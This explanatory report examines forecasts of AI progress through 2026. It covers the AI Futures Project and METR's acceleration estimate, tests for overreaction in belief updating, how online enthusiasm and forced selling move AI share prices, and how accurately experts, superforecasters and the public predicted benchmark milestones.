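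Forecasts from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, suggest that people who saw the same news could still disagree. In 2025 its forecasters adapted Kokotajlo and Lifland's models but reached a later date, 2032, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how the AI 2027 team drifted towards that date during 2025 and then "snapped back". FutureSearch's own forecast moved only from 2032 to 2031. Its forecaster was struck by how many events resembled the AI 2027 scenario, including an AI model that became a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, but admitted that nobody can properly score a story for accuracy.

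New evidence explains this swing better than forecasters copying one another does. The measurements changed before the forecasts did, people outside the forecasting community noticed the same improvement in their own work, and forecasters who saw the same facts changed their forecasts by different amounts. Later results also support the direction of the swing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

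### One report in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). They used an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

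METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that guess, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, even Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group published its new forecast five days after METR's report and called the report the biggest reason for it.

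A result that surprising should change a forecaster's estimate a lot, but it should also make her question the measurement. The same report can justify very different conclusions, depending on what people believed before. Suppose a report like METR's has an 80% chance of appearing if AI really has sped up research that much, and a 10% chance if it hasn't. If Nora gave such a speed-up a 4% chance of being real before reading the report, she should raise her estimate to 25%. Omar, who started at 30%, should go to 77%.

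In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that more people should have been in Omar's position. AI companies had been describing their internal speed-up for months, and he asked what else people had expected METR to find. He thought many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to update, but worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

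People outside Anthropic had some reason to wait for METR, because a company benefits when others believe its technology is improving quickly. But outsiders cannot easily check METR's report. The public version omits the evidence behind METR's conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR judges the difficulty of the test questions.

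The AI Futures Project backed up its forecast with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these also depended on Anthropic's figures, such as a chart of how much of the company's research work AI could do and employees' estimates of how much faster AI made them. If those figures were too optimistic, every method that relied on them would be too.

Many other people revised their dates at the same time. Mowshowitz discussed new forecasts by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. These people were largely responding to the same METR report, so their forecasts add evidence beyond it only to the extent that they drew on other information.

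### A test for overreaction

Economists can test whether someone changes their mind too much without deciding what that person should have believed. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who learn something should, on average, become more certain. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p.

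If someone reasons correctly, the expected movement in her forecast equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. She can't predict which way her next change will go, because if she could, she should already have made it. The expected value of her next probability, q, is therefore her current probability, p. If movement is measured as (q − p)² and uncertainty as p(1 − p), then the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty both equal the expected value of q² minus p².

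Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

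A forecaster might give an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a fixed date, then change to 30%, 60% and finally 40%. Her movement is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.17. Her uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24, so her movement is 17 times the reduction in her uncertainty.

The rule is about averages, though, and a single path can differ a lot from the average by chance. In the coin example, the chance rises to 50% and then falls to zero in one case out of four, even though the observer does everything right. The forecaster's question is also still open. If the milestone doesn't arrive, her last step from 40% to 0% will bring her total movement to 0.33, compared with the 0.25 she should expect on average.

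Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much a single series of forecasts would have to move to be strong evidence that the forecaster reasoned incorrectly. They proved that if a person starts at 50% and reasons correctly, her total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31, which is still nearly eight times the movement in the example.

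The test becomes useful with many paths. The researchers applied it to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal habit. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair showed almost no excess movement after the researchers removed rapid changes that were probably noise.

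The AI Futures Project's published histories can't be tested the same way, because they mostly record dates, and the test requires repeated probabilities for the same event by the same deadline. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected values, however erratic, proves bad reasoning unless one also knows how uncertain the person was. Median dates have a similar weakness. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 55% chance by the end of 2035, with the difference spread evenly. Her median is mid-2033. News that lowers both chances by five percentage points moves her median to the end of 2035, so a small change of mind can be reported as a delay of two and a half years.

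Kokotajlo gave one usable probability, a 50% chance in August 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027, so his probability of arrival before 2029 must have risen. If it rose to 80%, his movement was 0.09 and his uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16. The two amounts are equal for any single change that starts at 50%, so the test could not have detected an overreaction here.

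Some of the movement in forecasts is probably noise. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster compared his dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after looking more closely at his own numbers. He noted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Large random errors of this kind would also show up as excess movement, as would copying a crowd that had overreacted, so failing a test for excess movement would not show why someone had moved too much.

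In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the same is true of AI news, people would have made too much of a clumsy product launch like GPT-5's and too little of months of steady measurements. That would fit Mowshowitz's complaint about slow updating, but nobody has tested it on AI forecasts.

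### When a community relies on one model

Before AI 2027, much of the AI safety community's discussion of timelines relied on a single report. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft that estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI capable of transforming the economy. She estimated the computation required from "biological anchors". One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The largest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over evolution, about 10⁴¹.

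Cotra then forecast how quickly computing would become cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how quickly better methods would reduce the amount of computing needed. Her median was about 2050. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky drew on her report, among others, when he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2060. Lifland later recalled that his view in 2021 had been roughly similar to Karnofsky's. Treating Cotra's and Karnofsky's dates as separate opinions would have counted much of her evidence twice. The 2022 survey of whom forum members deferred to suggests that many people relied on her.

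Cotra's least accurate input was her estimate of progress in methods. She assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability would halve every two to three years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months since 2012. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Her assumptions about hardware prices and spending were much more accurate. Nobody yet knows whether the biological anchors were a good guide, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain uses is little help in estimating how much a quite different kind of machine would need.

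Cotra had published her spreadsheet, so readers could have replaced her halving time with their own and gotten an earlier date. Those who took only the year 2050 inherited the error and could not tell which assumption to watch. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Lifland moved to 2038 in January 2024, partly, he recalled, because he had thought more about her change.

To avoid depending on one measure, the AI Futures Project made three estimates in August 2026 of when coding would be fully automated, one each from time horizons, how much AI sped up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. But the three methods shared the rest of the model, and the same people had chosen the inputs, with an acknowledged risk that they would favour what they already believed. Less than three months later, METR's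 report implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model.

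## How does online belief about AI affect share prices?

Share prices can move a long way on a day when nobody has learned anything about AI, although commentators often treat price changes as judgments of the technology. Investors do trade when they change their minds about AI, but they also buy a share because many people are talking about it or because they expect to sell it to somebody more enthusiastic. Sometimes they sell because a lender makes them.

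### Buying whatever is on the screen

Individual, or retail, investors cannot study thousands of companies, so they tend to buy shares in the ones they notice. *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined what happened to those shares afterwards, using counts of how many customers of the trading app Robinhood held each share between May 2018 and August 2020.

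In a 2021 draft of the study, the researchers picked out the shares whose number of holders had grown by the largest percentage each day, which gave about ten cases a day and almost 5,000 in all. Over the next month, these shares did 4.7% worse on average than a standard benchmark. The shortfall was larger when the number of holders rose more sharply, from 1.8% for rises of at least 10% in a day to 19.6% for rises of at least 750%, which happened only 45 times.

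The researchers call these days "herding episodes", but the counts show only that many people bought at once. Some customers may have copied others on Reddit. Others were probably responding to the app, which had a "Top Mover" list of the 20 shares whose prices had changed most that day, in either direction. Other websites usually gave the day's winners more prominence than its losers. Robinhood's customers bought winners and losers heavily, while other individual investors preferred the winners.

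The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million, so Barber and colleagues could compare companies just above that cutoff with similar ones just below it. Robinhood's customers were more likely to buy shares in the listed companies. Being on the list attracted buyers, much as being on a forum's front page attracts votes.

The poor returns are consistent with a crowd pushing the price too high before it drifts back. They were worse after March 2020, when many more individuals were trading. But they appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion. The data also end two years before ChatGPT came out, so they are at best a guide to what might happen to a small company that attracts the AI crowd. They are not evidence that the same crowd could overprice Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which is worth trillions.

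### How a price can move without news

Suppose Priya thinks an AI company's shares are worth $100 each. They cost $120, but she buys because enthusiasm is spreading on the forums she reads and she expects to sell at $140 next month. Her purchase helps raise the price, and other people may take the rise as a sign that buyers know something they don't. If the enthusiasm fades, she will sell at once, even though her opinion of the company hasn't changed.

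Borrowed money can have a stronger effect on share prices than beliefs about AI. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $200 and holds $300 of AI shares, and its lender won't let it hold more than three times its own money. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund holds $270 of shares and still owes $200, so only $70 is its own and it may hold no more than $210. It has to sell $60 of shares, more than a fifth of what it has left, even if its managers are as optimistic about AI as ever. If sales by many such funds push the price down another 5%, it has to sell $21 more.

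Investors who never borrow can join the selling, because a falling price worries them too. Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, says this kind of selling leads to more selling, and can stop for almost no reason once people hold few enough shares. He thinks buying led to more buying in a similar way that spring, when some AI suppliers' shares seemed to rise 5% every other day without much change in their businesses.

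### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

A simpler version spread on X over the following weekend, that a Chinese start-up had matched Silicon Valley for $6 million. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of Apple's American download chart. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing the company's value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

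By then R1 had been out for a week and the cost figure for a month. The delay suggests that many investors reacted to the attention R1 was getting rather than to the model itself. But some may have needed a week to work out what R1 meant for chip sales, and the chatbot's popularity was new information.

The news was not obviously bad for Nvidia. If a company can train a good model cheaply, it may need fewer chips. But cheaper AI may also lead people to use much more of it, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the time. Nvidia's shares regained about half of their losses the next day and reached new records that summer. This doesn't show that Monday's sellers were wrong, because too much else happened in those months. They were selling on evidence that AI was improving faster than they had thought.

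### A statistic about failed pilots

In August 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a report on how companies were using AI. *Fortune* covered it on 18 August under a headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and the figure spread quickly on social media. On 19 August the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell about 1.5%. Nvidia fell 3.5%, and the software company Palantir fell more than 9%. Many commentators blamed the report for these falls.

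The researchers drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. For AI tools built for a particular task, they estimated that 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting benefit. By that count, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The other 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot, some of which never considered such a tool. The researchers also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies were using chatbots of their own for work.

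Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. Citron Research, the firm that had bet against GameStop, had called Palantir overpriced. The head of the US Federal Reserve was due to speak on Friday. The report may well have contributed, but the size of the fall doesn't show how much.

Journalists have to explain the market every day, even when little happens. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on 14 September 2026, or about 0.6%, which is an ordinary day's movement. A change this small needs no explanation, although the one the headline suggests is reasonable, since a slowdown could reduce AI companies' profits.

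### The falls of late 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for much of the next two months. Some of the news was clearly bad for AI companies. In mid-October the Chinese chipmaker CXMT announced technical progress, and shares in its South Korean rival SK Hynix fell 9% in a day, according to CFi.CN's *AI抛售血洗亚洲* (2026). On 3 November, American voters backed ballot measures to restrict data centres and candidates who promised to do so.

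Two days after the election, technology shares had one of their worst days in years. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11.2% during the day. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, who now expected growth in technology companies' investment to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. These were sensible reasons to value chipmakers less that had nothing to do with whether AI worked.

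Forced selling made the falls larger. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates* reports that, by early November, five trading days of selling had undone all of hedge funds' net purchases of AI shares since the start of 2025. Brokers in Taiwan and Hong Kong demanded more collateral from wealthy clients who had borrowed to buy shares, according to a Bloomberg report retold by CFi.CN. Travis Lundy, an independent analyst in Hong Kong, thought some investors' bad October had set off a chain of sales in November, and that few people had changed their view of the future.

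Thoelcke (2026), in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?*, mostly agrees. Nvidia's shares had lost 22.6% in a month, though its latest quarterly revenue was more than double that of a year earlier. Borrowing by funds probably made the fall faster and deeper, but Nvidia's board was also investigating its chief executive, and investors had begun to worry about how AI companies would pay for their data centres.

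The week that ended on 20 November was harder to explain. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 8.6%, and Kawa could not find one event that accounted for it. He thinks investors had been waiting for something to end the slump, such as the election or Nvidia's results, and began to act on the price itself when nothing did. If he is right, this was herding, because people were selling in response to other people's sales. But his account may leave out a cause, because Robinhood owns his employer and he disclosed that he could not write about companies whose share offerings Robinhood was helping to sell.

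Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) attributes a sharp fall on 25 November partly to new US tariffs on 14 trading partners. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its accounts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). None of these articles gives forum discussion as a main cause, and the big sellers they identify are professional funds.

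### Did small investors sell a record amount?

On the afternoon of 5 November, a member of r/wallstreetbets, the Reddit forum behind the GameStop episode, celebrated the day's selling in a post that received 557 upvotes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Retail just had its biggest single-day stock dump since the COVID crash* (2026) cited the post and called the claim in its title a rare and important signal. It also described the selling as "coordinated" but gave no evidence for this.

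The claim came from Vanda Research, which tracks trading by individuals. According to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026), CNBC had published Vanda's figures with less than an hour of trading left. Individuals then bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the final total the next day. The table shows net selling (sales minus purchases) of shares in individual companies.

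| When | Net selling by individuals |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | $502 million |
| 28 July 2026 | $213 million |
| 5 November 2026, before the last hour's buying | $338 million |
| 5 November 2026, whole day | $151 million |

The final figure was less than half the one that had spread, and it wasn't the highest of 2026. *散户投降* (樊, 2026) reported at the time that Vanda had called the July figure the largest since the pandemic crash. Individual investors traded an average of $15.7 billion a day in single-company shares in 2026, so their net selling on 5 November was about 1% of a normal day's trading. These totals also leave out funds that hold many companies, which individuals were buying in July while they sold single-company shares.

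Small investors were soon buying again. Over the five trading days to 12 November, they bought a net $1.86 billion of Nvidia while its price fell 8.6%, according to EconoTimes' *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions* (2026). But Kawa reports that on 20 November, Robinhood's customers sold more shares in individual companies, net, than on any earlier day that year. The day before, they had bought more, net, than on all but one previous day.

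### What can a share price reveal about AI progress?

A share is a claim on one company's future profits, which depend on much more than how good AI is. Suppose new results convince investors that AI will be more useful than they thought, so they raise their forecast of total spending on AI chips by 20%. The same results show that a rival's chips work well, so they cut their forecast of one company's share of that spending from 80% to 60%. They now expect the company's revenue to be 10% lower than before (1.2 × 60/80 = 0.9). Its shares should fall even though the news about AI is good, as Nvidia's did after DeepSeek released R1.

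Demand for AI also contributed to falls in the share prices of Alphabet, which owns Google, and Intel. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever. Growth in its search advertising had slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI answers. Intel's shares fell 29% the next day, after it forecast weak sales of personal computers because demand from AI companies had made memory chips so expensive.

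Interest rates also affect share prices, especially when investors expect most of a company's profits to come many years later. A payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $46 today at an interest rate of 8%, and about $42 at 9%. A rise of one percentage point therefore cuts the value of a profit expected in ten years by about 9%, even if the profit forecast stays the same. In early December 2026 investors expected the American central bank to raise rates within days.

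These influences help to explain why AI shares did badly in one of the best months for AI progress. On 20 November, the day of Robinhood's record selling, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, and the community that maintains the proof-checking software Lean certified it as correct the next day. The proof didn't make it easier to get permission for a data centre in Texas. Share prices also respond only to surprises, so investors who already expected AI to improve quickly had less reason to pay more when it did.

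Sales are a more direct sign of whether customers find AI useful. Xinhua cites media reports that OpenAI's revenue in November was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, after a muted response to its latest model. This is some evidence that the model impressed customers less than OpenAI had hoped. But customers may have preferred a competitor's model, in which case the shortfall is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

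In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed long-term interest rates as a better guide than share prices to what investors expect from AI. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich soon, or to kill everybody, has less reason to save, so borrowers should have to offer more interest. Inflation-adjusted rates were low when they wrote, and they concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy in the next few decades. By December 2026 the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. But rising inflation can also push up rates, so this does not show that lenders now expect AI to have such large effects.

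### Does having money at stake help?

There is still a good case for taking share prices more seriously than posts. An investor who is wrong about AI loses money, so she has more reason than a forum poster to check her facts and look for mistakes in other people's thinking. She can also profit from a crowd's excessive enthusiasm by selling shares short.

Barber and colleagues found that short selling increased around Robinhood's buying rushes. The absence of poor returns in companies worth over $1 billion also suggests that a small crowd's mistakes don't distort the prices of large companies much. Investors did not sell everything indiscriminately in late 2026 either. Kawa points out that options traders expected large companies' shares to move together much less than they usually do in a crisis, and on 4 December five of the eleven sectors of the S&P 500 did not fall. Anyone who is sure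 that Nvidia's price is badly wrong would need to explain why investors with more money and better information have not already corrected it.

Investors may leave a mispriced share uncorrected because betting against it can ruin them. Melvin Capital lost more than half the value of its investments in a month by betting against GameStop. Optimists face a similar risk. Value Aligned Research Advisors, a hedge fund that focuses on AI, lost 33% in October 2026, and a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell after such a loss even if its long-term view is correct. Having money at stake also doesn't always make people more open-minded. StockTwits users who had just traded a share were more likely than others to seek out people who agreed with them.

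Trading also doesn't correct beliefs that nobody can profit from, such as a forecast of human extinction. High prices for AI shares are therefore not evidence that investors think AI is safe. Prediction markets, where people bet on stated events, can separate beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about one company's profits, but they can't reward a correct forecast of extinction either.

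## How accurate have the public, experts and forecasters been about AI progress?

Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Since 2022, several groups have forecast when AI would reach specific milestones, and enough of the dates have passed to compare their forecasts. These are a better record of how wrong people were about AI than share prices, which also reflect beliefs about profits, interest rates and other investors.

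### A tournament just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

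Four of the answers were about tests of AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
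| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were connected, because a general improvement in AI raises all four scores. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 under the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. If they all had a single cause, the chance could be as high as 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Each group therefore had one large surprise rather than four separate ones, and the superforecasters' was larger.

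Specialists forecast climate technology less accurately than superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI specialists' better record may therefore reflect optimism about their field as well as knowledge of it.

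Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

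The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's, though it did not beat the trend rule either. Taking the median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament expected AI to improve slowly.

AI systems have since probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting skill, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

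### Why researchers' dates kept slipping

AI researchers made the same mistake in the same summer, although an earlier survey had suggested they were good at forecasting AI milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared two surveys that Katja Grace ran of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. In the early months after ChatGPT's release, Alexander counted six milestones that had arrived later than the median estimate and six that had arrived earlier.

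Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median estimate and none later. The researchers surveyed expected five milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey. They also gave future dates for some things AI had already done. A program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

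Alexander suspects that many researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard. Someone who does this will be right whenever the milestone really is five years away, but if asked again six years later, will give a date six years later than before. Between the two surveys, the median estimate moved back by about three years, half the shift this habit would produce.

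Many respondents probably had no settled view. The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways that should have meant the same thing. The median answer was 2061 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2138 when it was about machines doing the same for every occupation.

### People who expected AI soon

The sample most likely to show an online herd's enthusiasm comes from AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through X and the website's newsletter, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

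| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
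| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts of test scores were much better than those in the tournament. They looked only a year ahead, and some people answered after OpenAI had shown that its o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath, which made a large rise easier to foresee. Respondents overestimated one test score, underestimated two, and came very close on the other two, so they did not generally expect too much progress.

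Their forecasts were least accurate on revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before. The survey also gave an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI calculated that the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the result, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

The respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge their accuracy.

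Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher AI test scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's scores but disagree about AGI, because some think the tests are a poor guide to how well AI does real work.

Ajeya Cotra ranked third of 421 forecasters on roughly ten questions about 2025. In the 2022 survey of whom forum members deferred to on timelines, they named her more often than anyone but themselves. Members who had copied her forecasts for 2025 would have done well, although ranking that high on so few questions probably also took some luck.

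### The expert panel falls behind

Experts, superforecasters and members of the public on a Forecasting Research Institute panel give new forecasts each month. Forum users corrected the panel's misleading question wording in late 2025. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered one early round.

AI progress overtook some of the survey's forecasts almost immediately. In the round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the set had only 15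 problems, so the experts had expected about two correct answers by the end of 2026 and GPT-5.2 gave five. The forecast was too low, but a test with so few problems is also a very coarse measure.

In a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The median answers were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public, up from a measured 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

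The experts expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. They had extrapolated roughly the average rate from 2019 to 2025. At the recent rate, with a doubling time closer to four months, the time horizon would have reached more than six hours by December.

People who worked on these measurements also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by December the best AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast less than two months after making it and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

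By November METR needed longer tasks to tell the best models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. He does not give the success rate, so his figure cannot be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which are for 80% success.

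The spring panel also estimated when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, which allows a rough comparison. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the Mythos figure of about three hours has since doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

Any single time horizon could be badly wrong, partly because METR has few very long tasks and sometimes has to estimate how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that such errors could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time barely changed. At the current rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. Even if METR's figure for Mythos were that much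 too high, AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon in early 2027, well before any group's median date.

### Who came closest?

In Todd's scorecard of October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies generally overestimated it, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

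Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers. He expected the best AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, and 97% by 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents, a self-selected crowd from X and a newsletter, answered several months before Todd and came within one percentage point of the 2025 result. On this test, they did better than most of the expert panel.

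AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In summer 2025, by Victoria Bazir's account, experts on the panel saw a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

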